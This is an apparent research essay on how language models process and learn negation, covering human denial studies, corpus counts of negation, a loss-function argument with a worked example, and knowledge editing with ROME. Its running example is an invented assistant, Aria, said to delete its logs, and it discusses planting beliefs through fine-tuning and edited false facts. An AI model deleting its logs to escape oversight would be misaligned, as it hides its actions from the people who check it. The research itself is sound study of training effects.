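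Findings about individual attention heads may not carry over from one set of sentences to another. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traced a small, older model's handling of negation to a few heads. Disabling them made the model less sensitive to negation on the main test sentences but more sensitive on a second set.

### How people read a denial

Psychologists have long suspected that people also start with the idea being denied. In the 1983 experiment that Ettinger later adapted for BERT, participants read sentences like "A sparrow is not a vehicle" and pressed a key for true or false. People are usually slower to confirm a true negated sentence like that one than to reject a false one such as "A sparrow is not a bird". With affirmative sentences, they are usually slower to reject the false ones.

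Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, explained both this pattern and the brain responses by supposing that a reader splits the sentence into a claim, "a sparrow is a vehicle", and its denial. The reader first compares the claim with what they know, notices a mismatch, and only then applies the "not", which takes extra time.

The same pattern of slower responses appeared in an experiment described in *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, where participants only had to report whether a sentence had mentioned the objects in a picture. The slower responses are therefore not just a side effect of asking people to judge truth. The brain responses are harder to interpret because, as *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* notes, they may reflect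 how closely the words in a sentence are related. "Vehicle" is a surprising word after "sparrow", whether or not the reader briefly thinks of a sparrow as a vehicle.

Other results suggest the first step is optional. According to *Brain Inhibitory Mechanisms Are Involved in the Processing of Sentential Negation*, "Zebras are not stripy" and "Ladybirds are stripy" produce the same brain response, with no sign of an extra stage. Context probably helps too. *Exploring Modality Switching Effects in Negated Sentences* discusses an older proposal that people can process a negation immediately if it denies something a listener might have believed. BERT also did much better on negated sentences that someone might actually say.

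### How people remember a denial

A reader who understands a denial may still misremember it. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, compared two ways people might store a denial. Under the *fusion* model, they convert it into its opposite, so that "Tom is not guilty" becomes "Tom is innocent". Under the *schema-plus-tag* model, they store the idea with a marker attached, roughly "guilty" plus "not", and can later forget the marker. Participants lost the "not" more often when the word had no clear opposite, such as "charismatic", than when it had one, such as "warm", whose opposite is "cold".

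Maciuszek and Polczyk (2017), in *There was not, they did not*, tested how people remember denials over time. Participants heard a one-minute description of a house that mentioned six objects as present and six as absent. The test listed these 12 objects and six unmentioned ones, and participants marked each as present or not. Those tested immediately wrongly marked, on average, 1.66 of the denied objects and 1.82 of the unmentioned ones as present, a negligible difference. For those tested a week later, the figures were 3.01 and 1.84. Children of five and six showed the same effect after one day, and were as likely to report a denied object as one the story had contained.

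The researchers cautioned that merely mentioning an object, rather than using the word "not", might be enough to make people remember it as present, and a follow-up supports that reading. Maciuszek, Polak and Sekulak (2019), in *There is no item vs. I wish there were an item*, replaced the explicit denials for half of the participants with sentences like "I plan to add a fireplace", which imply that something is missing without using "not". A week later, both groups wrongly remembered about 2.9 of the six missing objects as present, almost exactly what they would have scored by tossing a coin. People seem to have remembered that the recording mentioned a fireplace but forgotten what it said about it, which is different from firmly believing that the house had one.

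Denial can also weaken a memory. Maciuszek and Polczyk describe an experiment in which people watched a filmed tour of an apartment and then answered questions about it. Those who correctly denied that a carpet was a certain colour were later more likely to forget the carpet than those who correctly confirmed its colour. Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) accordingly treat negation as acting on the memory itself, not just as a label that people may forget.

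An explicit denial still works better than leaving a falsehood uncorrected. Weil, Schul and Mayo (2019), in *Correction of Evident Falsehood Requires Explicit Negation*, showed people either "Honey is made by butterflies" or "Honey is not made by butterflies" and then tested their memory for single words. Across five experiments, the false idea (butterflies) was generally stronger in memory, relative to the true one (bees), after the falsehood than after its denial, even though everyone could tell that the claim was false. The difference was small in the first pair of experiments, where participants rated "butterflies" 5.44 after the falsehood and 5.31 after the denial on a scale from 1 (seemed new) to 8 (seemed familiar).

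### Where the likeness to models stops

Merely mentioning an idea can make it more available to both people and models. BERT, for example, answered "talk" because the word appeared before an unrelated question. This resemblance doesn't establish that models lose the "not" for the same reason people do.

The timing is different, though. On the two-step account, people start with the denied idea and correct it, usually within a second or two. In Gemma, information about "not" reaches the last token around layers 22 to 25, before the heads in layers 28 to 31 bring in most of their information from "Spain". The model therefore seems to reduce its retrieval of "Madrid" from the start, instead of retrieving it and then rejecting it. However, Yoon and colleagues warn that their separate interventions do not establish a single sequence of steps.

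The memory experiments differ even more from training. The participants heard each denial once, mostly remembered it correctly a few minutes later, and forgot the "not" over the following week. A model's weights stay the same between conversations, so it doesn't forget anything while unused. If a fine-tuned model has lost the "not", it did so during training, possibly over thousands of repetitions of the same denial. None of these experiments repeated a denial to people that often.

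The mechanisms that Yoon and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues describe start with a "not" in the prompt and suppress a fact the model already knows. The model may have no earlier fact to suppress about Aria, the invented assistant, and a plain question about what Aria does with its logs contains no "not" to trigger the suppression. A model trained on denials will answer that question correctly only if training has changed what it retrieves about Aria. Neither group tested this by training a model on denials of a new fact.

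## How common is negation in the text models learn from?

A common explanation for models' trouble with negation is that negation is rare in their training data. This is plausible for models trained on picture captions, but hard to defend for models trained on books, conversations and web pages. It also depends on what is supposed to be rare: negation cues, denials of a particular fact (even in text full of cues), or cases where it matters whether a model takes the negation into account.

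### Eight datasets

Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, counted the negation in eight datasets for training and testing models on language understanding. To find it, they trained a program on Conan Doyle stories in which annotators had marked the negation cues. The program detects words like "not" and "never", affixes as in "impossible" and "careless", and verbs such as "deny" and "avoid". It scored 94 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cues and false alarms.

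The researchers then read a sample of the negations and asked whether removing each one would change the right answer. "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" is a negative review because of "not". A review that calls a film's "unrelenting wretchedness" exhausting is negative with or without "un-", so a model can ignore the prefix and still classify the review correctly.

| Dataset | Task | Sentences with negation | Negations a model can ignore |
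|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Answer questions that need common sense | 14.5% | 45% |
| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 0.8% | None in the sample |
| QQP | Decide whether two questions mean the same | 8.1% | 97% |
| STS-B | Rate how similar two texts are | 7.1% | 96% |
| QNLI | Decide whether a text answers a question | 8.7% | 98% |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense twice | 8.2% | 100% |
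| WSC | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 26.2% | 100% |
| SST-2 | Judge whether a film review is positive | 16.0% | 63% |

The researchers estimate that 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences in general English contain negation. Of these datasets, only WSC reaches that range, but it has just 804 sentences, and none of the negations in the sample affected an answer. Fine-tuning a model on these datasets would therefore give it little practice with negation, and testing a model on them would hardly show whether it ignored negation.

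### Where the figures for general English come from

More recent papers often quote similar figures. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, write that over 28% of sentences from books and 27% of those from conversations contain negation. These figures come from Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), who ran an earlier detection program over about 11 million sentences in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*.

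| Kind of text | Sentences with negation |
|---|---|
| Written conversations | 29.9% |
| Film reviews | 29.0% |
| Books | 28.5% |
| Spoken conversations | 27.4% |
| Book reviews | 22.6% |
| OntoNotes, a mixed collection with much news | 17.1% |
| Wikipedia | 8.7% |

The 2022 study's range for general English leaves out Wikipedia and OntoNotes, which have the two lowest rates of negation. Compared with Wikipedia, most of the eight datasets look ordinary. QNLI, whose passages come from Wikipedia articles, has the same rate as Wikipedia, so no negation was lost in making the dataset. The books were 500 titles from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old works, and may not represent modern books. The share of sentences containing negation differs more than threefold between kinds of text. The often-repeated estimate of a quarter of English sentences, which Rezaei and Blanco (2025) also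 quote in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, does not show this difference.

Counting cues also overstates the number of denials, because a word like "careless" counts as a cue even when the sentence denies nothing. For *Can large language models generate salient negative statements?*, Arnaout and Razniewski (2023) asked crowdworkers for negative statements about subjects such as Lebanon and jogging. About 14% of the results had a negative word but a positive meaning, like "Lebanon isn't devoid of historical sites".

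### Captions are short of negation

Negation is rare in descriptions of pictures. Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016), in *Pragmatic factors in image description*, searched two large collections of crowdworkers' descriptions for words such as "no", "not" and "without". They found them in 0.56% of the descriptions in one collection and 0.54% in the other. Hossain and colleagues (2020) found negation in 1.2% of the sentences in SNLI, a dataset built from picture captions, but their program also counted negative affixes.

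The only direct count at web scale also covers captions. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found negation in only 0.70% of the 414 million web captions in LAION-400M, a dataset that developers use to train public versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Captions average about nine words, which explains some of the gap with other text but not all of it. The captions have about one negation cue per 1,200 words, while Wikipedia has roughly one per 250, if its sentences average 22 words, as the ones Tan and Blanco collected do.

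Many of the negations in the captions also don't describe the picture. One caption, about cooking ribs, reads "You will NOT fail with this technique". Another is a headline about a politician criticised for not doing enough about fuel prices. A model can't learn what "not" means by matching captions like these to their pictures.

CLIP handles negation poorly, as the scarcity explanation predicts. When Park and colleagues gave it a picture of a face and two captions, such as "a person wearing glasses" and "a person not wearing glasses", it chose the correct one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then fine-tuned its text encoder on 229,000 machine-written captions, many of which mentioned plausible objects that were missing from the picture. Accuracy rose from 67% to 80% on a test of whether an object is present, but only from 57% to 63% on a harder test with more varied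 negations. The new captions contained more negations, and those negations matched the pictures better, so the experiment can't show how much each change helped.

### Nobody has counted the web pages

Language models pretrain mostly on running text from the web, and there appears to be no published count of negation in the large open collections of it, such as C4, the Pile, Dolma and FineWeb. Jiacheng Liu built a search engine, infini-gram, that can quickly count any string of words in four open pretraining collections totalling 5 trillion tokens. Counting "not" and "never" with such a tool would be easy. Estimating the share of sentences with any form of negation would take more work, because negative affixes are harder to find by matching strings. For example, a search for words starting with "a" would find "attention" as well as "atypical".

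Without a count for web text, the best guess is that its rate of negation falls between Wikipedia's 9% and the 30% of written conversations, since the web contains both encyclopedic prose and many chats and reviews. At 25 tokens per sentence, the web text that Tice and colleagues used for their small models comes to 20 billion sentences, and even at Wikipedia's rate about 1.8 billion of them would contain negation. Rezaei and Blanco found roughly 3 million sentences on Wikipedia alone with a single "not", "n't" or "never" attached to the main verb.

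Some kinds of negation are becoming more common. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found that "rather than", which Tan and Blanco count as a negation cue, was about seven times as frequent in 2026 preprints as in papers from a 2019 language-processing conference. "X, not Y" also became much more frequent, though "instead of" became less so. Other differences between the two collections may account for part of the rise. "Rather than" was even more frequent in papers written by two of OpenAI's GPT models. If AI-written text makes up a growing share of the web, later models will probably train on more contrasts like these, in which the writer denies one thing while asserting another.

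### More negation is not enough

Other experiments count against the scarcity of negation as the main explanation. Half the sentences in Kassner and Schütze's artificial training set contained a negation, yet their model could not infer that a subject described as "not bad" was good. Zhou and colleagues found that a modern model responds to "not" from early in pretraining but then gives the wrong answer because stronger associations override it. A model trained on too few negations should not respond to "not" at all.

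*This is not a Dataset* (2023) reports a more direct test of whether enough negated data would solve the problem. The researchers fine-tuned models to label sentences as true or false. A model trained only on affirmative sentences mislabelled nearly all the negative ones, and adding negative sentences to the training set greatly improved the results. But models trained on sentences about opposites failed on other kinds of sentence, and vice versa. The researchers concluded that the models had learned recurring sentence patterns without understanding negation. Pretraining on billions of varied sentences might teach something more general than fine-tuning on this repetitive set did.

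### Why people write denials

People mostly use negation to deny something that someone might expect. Van Miltenburg and colleagues give the example of Queen Elizabeth, who was known for wearing dresses. If she appeared in jeans, someone might remark that she wasn't wearing a dress, but nobody would remark that she wasn't wearing jeans if she appeared in a dress, although that would be equally true.

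Their picture descriptions follow the same pattern, even though the crowdworkers were told to describe only what they could see. More than half of the nearly 900 descriptions with a negation mention something missing, such as a graduate without a cap. About a third are about people without shirts. To write "without a cap", the writer has to know that American students usually wear caps at graduation, which the picture doesn't show.

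Different people also notice different absences, so whether a writer uses a negation depends on their expectations as well as on the facts. Each picture had five descriptions by different people. In both collections, 86% of the pictures with any negation had it in only one of the five descriptions.

Arnaout and Razniewski call a negative statement *salient* if it is surprising, unexpected or useful to the reader. "Penguins can't fly" is salient because most birds can, while "penguins can't run for presidency" is true but pointless. One source of salient statements is search engine queries such as "why doesn't Amazon accept PayPal", which people type because they expected Amazon to accept it. Another is Wikipedia's edit history. When an editor corrects only a name or a number, the old version is a mistake somebody made, so denying it may be useful.

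A denial is therefore good evidence that the claim was in circulation, but much weaker evidence that the claim is true. Denials are not always reliable either. The researchers rated 33% of the statements collected from search queries as correct, 26% as wrong and 41% as too ambiguous to judge. Someone who asks why a company doesn't do something may be mistaken in thinking that it doesn't.

### How often a particular fact is denied

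People deny a claim only when they have a reason to, so text full of negation can still lack a denial of any given falsehood. Arnaout and Razniewski note that text collections mostly record what is true of a subject and contain little about what is not. Many pages name Madrid as the capital of Spain, but very few say that Toledo isn't the capital, and hardly any say that Oslo isn't. The absence of a claim doesn't show that it is false, since many true claims also go unwritten.

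This kind of rarity may help explain why BERT did worst on negated sentences that nobody has a reason to write. But a model that has learned that Madrid is the capital could infer that Toledo isn't, so a lack of written denials is not enough to explain why Yoon and colleagues' models answered "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital.

Popular myths are different because the text contains both the claim and its denial, often in the same article, since writers usually state a myth before correcting it. A search tool like infini-gram could compare how often "visible from the Moon" follows "is" and "is not" on pages about the Great Wall of China. This comparison would miss denials worded differently, and if an article quoted the myth to debunk it, the quote would wrongly count as support.

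The invented assistant Aria is a third case. If a model is trained only on documents denying that Aria deletes its logs, and it still answers that Aria deletes them, a shortage of denials can't be the reason.

### How often ignoring a negation costs anything

A model might see "not" billions of times and still learn little from it if ignoring the word rarely made its predictions worse. In most of the eight datasets, negations seldom affect the answer. Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020 in three datasets used to test whether one text follows from another. They judged that a model could ignore 76%, 48% and 52% of the negations in a sample from each. For example, if a text describes a man performing with a baton and "no shirt on", a model can ignore the negation when judging whether he is performing with a baton.

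Caption models can also do well in training while ignoring negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how CLIP can do this by treating a caption as an unordered bag of words. Finding a dog is usually enough to match "a dog not on the grass" with the right picture among many unrelated ones.

Models lose little by ignoring negation in these datasets, which fits their failures but doesn't predict them well. In the 2022 study, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on each dataset and compared its scores on negations that mattered and those that didn't. On QQP, where 97% of the negations make no difference, the score was 21% lower when the negation mattered. On CommonsenseQA, where only 45% make no difference, it was 24% lower. If models learned to ignore negation because it seldom mattered in the dataset, the drop should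 have been much larger on QQP. RoBERTa may have acquired much of the weakness earlier, when it was pretrained on ordinary text.

Nobody appears to have measured how much ignoring negation would worsen a model's predictions in pretraining itself. The datasets require one answer per example, whereas in pretraining a model has to predict every word that follows. Ordinary writing is full of passages where adding or removing a negation changes whether they make sense, so Rezaei and Blanco's suggestion that BERT had not seen such cases in pretraining is hard to believe if taken literally. In their own example, "The computer screen stayed blank" precedes "It didn't display any images", and the passage would contradict itself without the "n't". But a model trained to predict text sees only the version the writer wrote, not the faulty version, "It displayed some images", marked as wrong.

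## Why might next-token training store the link and lose the denial?

A model trains only on sentences that people chose to write. Even if every writer denies that Aria deletes its logs, training never directly corrects the model for predicting that Aria does. One can therefore argue that a model trained on denials will learn to connect Aria with deleting logs and lose the "not". Part of this argument follows from the mathematics of training. The rest depends on how far a change that training makes in one context spreads to others, which only experiments can settle.

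### What training on a denial changes

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a quantity called the *loss*. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues define the standard version in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019). In simplified notation, it is

loss = −Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

The sum has one term for each token in the training text. A term is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 100%, and it grows as that probability falls, reaching 1.0 at 36% and 4.6 at 1%.

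If each word is one token, "Aria does not delete its logs" contributes these terms after the first word:

| Preceding tokens | Token that training makes more likely |
|---|---|
| Aria | does |
| Aria does | not |
| Aria does not | delete |
| Aria does not delete | its |
| Aria does not delete its | logs |

Training on this sentence therefore makes "delete" more likely after "Aria does not". The writer meant to rule out "delete" in an affirmative statement about Aria, but no term in the loss specifically lowers the word's probability there.

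The probability of "delete" after "Aria does" falls slightly, because training raises the probability of "not" and all the probabilities must add up to 1. Welleck and colleagues show that training raises the logit of the token that came next in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to its own probability. If "delete" has a probability of 1% in both places, the push is +0.99 after "Aria does not" and −0.01 after "Aria does". Training also lowers "sing", "own" and every other word the writer didn't use there.

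Adding a term to the training loss can directly lower the probability of a chosen word. To stop models from repeating themselves, Welleck and colleagues proposed an *unlikelihood* term, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of an unwanted token. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) reports that training BERT with a similar term reduced its error rate on negated facts to below 4%, with no loss on plain facts. But someone has to choose which words to penalise, and ordinary training has no such step.

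The model learns to write "not" after "Aria does", so it would lose the denial only when a prompt mentions Aria in a different way, such as "Every night, Aria will".

### Does the change spread?

Nothing so far implies that the model will make a mistake. It could make "delete" more likely after "Aria does not" without changing its probability anywhere else, and the loss would be just as low. To predict a mistake, we also have to assume that training on the negated context makes "delete" more likely in contexts without the negation. This is plausible because the same weights compute the probabilities in both.

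The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Li and Wu's *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on invented facts such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", each worded in ten ways. The models learned that the two names go together and became much more likely to name Copperton than another city, but they were about as likely to give that answer after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "is".

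In that experiment, the models trained on plain statements and Zhang and colleagues tested them on negated ones, the reverse of the Aria case. The result makes it more likely that what models learn from negated statements spreads to plain ones, but doesn't demonstrate it.

Models also apply new associations in contexts where they make no sense. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After training on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model was more likely to call sand, polluted water and human skin vermilion. The effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs.

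Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found that models also connect unrelated facts. They gave groups of invented people a fact, such as living in Paris, and an arbitrary companion fact, such as programming in Java. During fine-tuning, the models saw the companion fact for only a fifth of the people, but they then tended to rank it near the top for the others too. Four examples per group were enough to produce this effect.

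Huang and colleagues explain this with a proof that training a very small network favours solutions that reuse a few patterns over ones that store many separate exceptions. When they merged two of the network's weight matrices into one, which doesn't change what it can compute, the network no longer extended the pattern to new people. So whether an association spreads depends on the network's design as well as the loss. A proof about such a small network is only a rough guide to a model with billions of weights.

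### A worked example with two features

Simple arithmetic shows how a link could spread and what would stop it. The following example is an illustration, not a model of a transformer, the type of network that language models use. Suppose that the logit of "delete" depends on only two features of the text:

logit = a + b (if Aria is present) + c (if Aria and "not" are both present)

Treating all other words as a single alternative turns the logit into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). Setting a to −4.6 gives "delete" a probability of 1%. We assume a stays fixed because the model learned it from a vast amount of other text. Both b and c start at zero.

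Suppose the model now trains only on denials, and "delete" follows "Aria does not" in 36% of them, while the rest use words like "erase" and "wipe". To match that, the logit has to rise by 4. Every training sentence contains both Aria and "not", so raising b reduces the loss exactly as much as raising c. Training therefore raises them equally, and each ends up at 2. After "Every night, Aria will", only b applies, so the logit is −2.6 and the probability of "delete" is 7%, although the model never trained on that context. If "delete" had followed "not" in 99% of the denials, that probability would be 50%.

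Further training on the same denials wouldn't help, because the model already predicts them as well as it can. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem in real models, where training stops pushing the model to learn the fact once the link between two names has reduced the loss as far as possible. When they reset the upper two-thirds of Llama 3 8B's layers, which held most of the link, and trained again, the model's score on multiple-choice questions rose from 58% to 71%.

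Now suppose the training data also includes an equal number of plain sentences about Aria that don't contain "delete", such as "Every night, Aria will back up its logs". These push b down and don't affect c. At first b still rises, because the upward push from the denials is about 35 times as strong as the downward push from the plain sentences. Later b falls, and c rises by nearly the same amount, which keeps the predictions on the denials accurate.

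| Stage of training | b | c | "delete" after "Every night, Aria will" | "delete" after "Aria does not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Denials only, at the end | 2 | 2 | 7% | 36% |
| Denials and plain sentences, at the worst point | 1.7 | 2.1 | 5% | 30% |
| Denials and plain sentences, much later | 0 | 4 | 1% | 35% |

In this example, undoing the spread takes more than ten times as much training as creating it, because the downward push on a probability shrinks as that probability falls. A short fine-tuning run could therefore end when the spread is near its worst, even if the training mix is good.

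The percentages depend on the two features starting from zero and being equally easy to learn. A real model has learned a lot about "not" in pretraining, which might make c easier to learn, but it might also have stronger tendencies that favour b.

### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, adding plain truths about the same subject to the training mix should shrink the spread. Tests of a related problem support this. In *inoculation prompting*, developers fine-tune a model on examples of bad behaviour but add an instruction that asks for it, hoping that the model will behave badly only when asked. The mathematical appendix to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) defines a ratio k between the effect of training without the instruction and the effect with it, and predicts that k will lie between 0 and 1 in many settings. In the example above, this ratio would be b / (b + c), or one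 half after training on denials alone.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) shows that adding a small set of clean examples, which contain the desired behaviour but not the unwanted one, reduced this leakage even when most examples contained both. The models could still produce the unwanted behaviour when explicitly asked, just as c stays high in the example while b falls. But these experiments trained behaviours, and clean examples might work differently on facts.

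The plain sentences probably have to be about the same subject as the denials. Half the sentences in Kassner and Schütze's artificial training set were affirmative, but the subjects on which BERT failed had appeared in only affirmative or only negated sentences. Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT fills a blank by analogy with the most similar training sentence, which often has the opposite polarity. Their accuracy figures don't show whether the wrong answers were the denied adjectives, so the result fits the argument but doesn't test it directly.

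The position of the denial should matter as well. In "Aria does not delete its logs", the "not" comes just before the word it affects. Suppose instead that a disclaimer stands at the top of a page, and that its signal has fallen to half strength by the time the model reaches "Aria will delete". The feature behind c is then half as strong, so b accounts for 80% of the learned change, and the probability of "delete" in a plain context rises to 20% instead of 7%. If the denial comes after the claim, as in "Aria will delete its logs. That is false", a model that reads from left to right has to predict "delete" before it reaches any denial, so training on that word is the same as for a plain assertion.

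Long documents make this worse. A 12-token disclaimer at the top of a 500-token report supplies 2.4% of the terms in the loss, and nearly all the rest come from text that states the claim as fact. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models still changed their beliefs after training on documents that began with a statement that their contents were false.

Surprising denials should spread more than expected ones, relative to the word's starting probability, even if its absolute probability remains low. Sun and colleagues found that a new word spread to other contexts mainly when the model had given it a probability below one in a thousand before training. The two-feature example behaves similarly. If training on denials raises "delete" from 0.01% to 36%, its probability in a plain context rises about 70-fold, to 0.7%. If it starts at 20%, its probability in a plain context rises only to 27%. Sun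 and colleagues reduced the spread by 50% to 95%, either by rewriting the training text or by discarding the largest changes to the weights.

Finally, the effect should depend on the type of question. A yes-or-no question about whether Aria deletes its logs already contains the word "delete", and the answer is "yes" or "no", neither of which appears in the denials, so a stronger link between "Aria" and "delete" doesn't by itself favour "yes". The link can affect the answer much more directly when the question is open, such as what Aria does at night. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Models that had mainly learned which names go together answered every direct question correctly, but Llama 3 8B got only 39% right when it had to combine two facts. Training on passages that conveyed each fact indirectly, without pairing the two names more often than others, raised this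 to 92.5%. A denial that avoids the usual pairing, such as "Every log Aria has ever written is still on the server", might work better for the same reason.

### Models know that many popular claims are false

Language models seem to believe fewer common myths than people do, which would be surprising if denials taught models to believe what people deny. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether each of 50 widely debunked claims was true, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8% of the claims, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. People accepted 51% in one set of results and 63% in another.

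The correct answer to all 50 questions on the test was "false", so a model that labels any sweeping claim about psychology false would score well even if it had learned nothing about the myths. Adding true statements of the same kind would have revealed this.

Models also appear to store arguments both for and against a myth. Koopman and Zuccon had models write short passages supporting the myths, then added these to the prompt as reference material. Belief in the myths rose to 65% for Llama 3.3 and 51% for Gemini, but fell from 8% to 4% for Llama 4. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the models may have been trained on more refutations than endorsements, but they had no access to the training data and leave the cause open.

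Even with these reservations, it is hard to argue that denials always teach the opposite of what they mean. But the argument predicts little harm from denials of myths. People who debunk the claim about the brain usually also explain that we use all of it, and the web has plenty of other text about brains. The invented Aria appears only in a few thousand denials, without any such background.

### Varied text makes the "not" worth learning

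Another objection is that ignoring denials should make a model worse at predicting the rest of the text. After "Aria does not delete its logs", a writer may well describe what an auditor found in them. A model that took the sentence to mean the opposite would be less likely to predict that, so with enough varied text, training should push the model towards handling the denial properly.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues give a precise version of this idea in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025). They note that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. In a collection of news articles where annotators had marked about 2% of the events as certainly false, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that tracks whether a text is reliable can therefore predict the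 next claim better.

To see whether training would produce this ability, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on pairs of invented facts, in which either both facts were correct or both were random. The models first memorised which answer went with which subject, and only much later learned to separate true pairs from false ones and use the difference. The two-feature example follows the same order, with the link learned quickly and the correction slowly. This also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that OLMo 2's accuracy on negated prompts first fell and then partly recovered during pretraining. So the objection may hold for pretraining on trillions of tokens but not for a fine-tuning run that stops after a few thousand documents.

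In this small world, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with its subject. If most text about Aria pairs it with deleting logs, a model that relied on frequency could treat the denied claim as the standard fact. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. It warns that without an explanation for this preference, nobody can predict when it will fail, as it might on errors that are consistent with one another.

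Models can learn to discount unreliable text if other training data contradicts it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). They gave famous people made-up aliases and fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about each alias, along with "definitions" that matched aliases to names. Each definition began with one of two random strings of characters. One string always marked correct definitions, and the other always marked wrong ones, which the answers contradicted. When the model later trained on new definitions, it absorbed more from those that began with the string for correct definitions.

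Krasheninnikov and colleagues used "is" and "is not" as the markers and skipped the first stage. On direct questions about who an alias was, the model did better with the "is" definitions. On questions about details, such as the country where the person had lived, it did no better with "is" than with "is not". So the negation affected the model's answers to only some kinds of question. In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) similarly found that statements in training text have a small effect on a model's behaviour that keyword matching can't explain.

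### A denial can be a reason to believe the claim

The last objection is that even if a model becomes more likely to link Aria with deleting logs, this is not an error, because people usually deny things that someone has suggested.

The inference can be quite strong. Suppose that 1% of AI assistants delete their logs, and that companies publish a denial 10% of the time if their assistant does this and 1% of the time if it doesn't. Someone who reads a company's denial should then raise their estimate that its assistant deletes logs from 1% to about 9%. This is close to the 7% in the two-feature example, so we can't tell from the size of a small increase whether a model has drawn a reasonable conclusion or only stored a link.

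Some of the spread is clearly not reasonable inference. Nobody would conclude from a text about joy that polluted water is vermilion, or from a few examples that people in Paris program in Java. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the markers were random strings, so they did not indicate why someone had written a definition. The model still absorbed the wrong definitions to some extent, and did slightly worse on questions about those aliases than on questions about aliases with no definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to the alias and the name appearing close together.

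An experimenter could separate the two explanations for Aria by changing who makes the denial. A denial in a company's press release gives a reader some reason for suspicion, while a report by auditors who counted the logs and found none missing should make the reader less suspicious than before. A model that reasons like this reader would answer differently after training on each kind of document. If it had only stored the link between the words, its belief rate would rise after both.

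## What happens when a negated fact is edited into a model?

Developers can change one fact in a model without retraining it by *knowledge editing*, which means directly changing a few of the model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Most research on editing concerns plain facts. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also edited denials into models, then asked the models plain questions about what had been denied. The models usually gave the answer that the edit had denied.

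### How locate-then-edit works

Most current editing methods build on ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the part of a model that recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual sentences, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject of each sentence. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal state at a time to its original value. Restoring the state in layer 15 at the last token of the subject brought back 8.7 of those points. At that token, the neurons in the middle layers mattered much more than the attention heads.

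Later methods therefore treat the last token of the subject as the decisive one. Liu and colleagues give the example "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", where the decisive token is "Darrieux". A model correctly completes this with "French", and the edit is meant to change the answer to "English". Researchers often insert false facts like this one because a model can't have learned them anywhere else.

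In the layer to be edited, a grid of weights, W, converts the neurons' activity into an update to the token's internal state. The editor needs two lists of numbers. The first, k, is what goes into W when the model processes "Darrieux", and it works as a label for the person. The second, m, is what W would have to put out for the model to answer "English". To find m, the researchers leave the weights alone and adjust the output itself, step by step, until "English" becomes likely after the prompt. Then they calculate a change to the weights, Δ, such that

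(W + Δ)k ≈ m

For one fact, the simplest solution is

Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

ROME refines this with statistics from Wikipedia text so that the edit disturbs other facts less. A successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts.

The formula also shows that the output for any other token, with input k′, changes by (m − Wk) multiplied by kᵀk′ / kᵀk. This ratio is 1 if k′ equals k and 0 if k′ is perpendicular to k, so the edit applies fully to Darrieux and hardly at all to most other names.

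The same formula explains why "not" causes problems. In these models, a token's internal state depends only on the text up to that point. "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" are identical through the name, so the ratio is 1 for both and the edit has exactly the same effect at "Darrieux" in each. The model can only treat the two sentences differently later, when it combines the new information with the rest of the sentence.

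If the researchers now edit in "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", the label k stays the same because the "not" comes after the name. Only m changes, since it now has to make "English" likely after "is not". An m that makes "English" likely in any sentence about Darrieux's language would do this. ROME has a safeguard that discourages changes to how the model continues "Danielle Darrieux is a", but that protects general facts, such as her being an actress.

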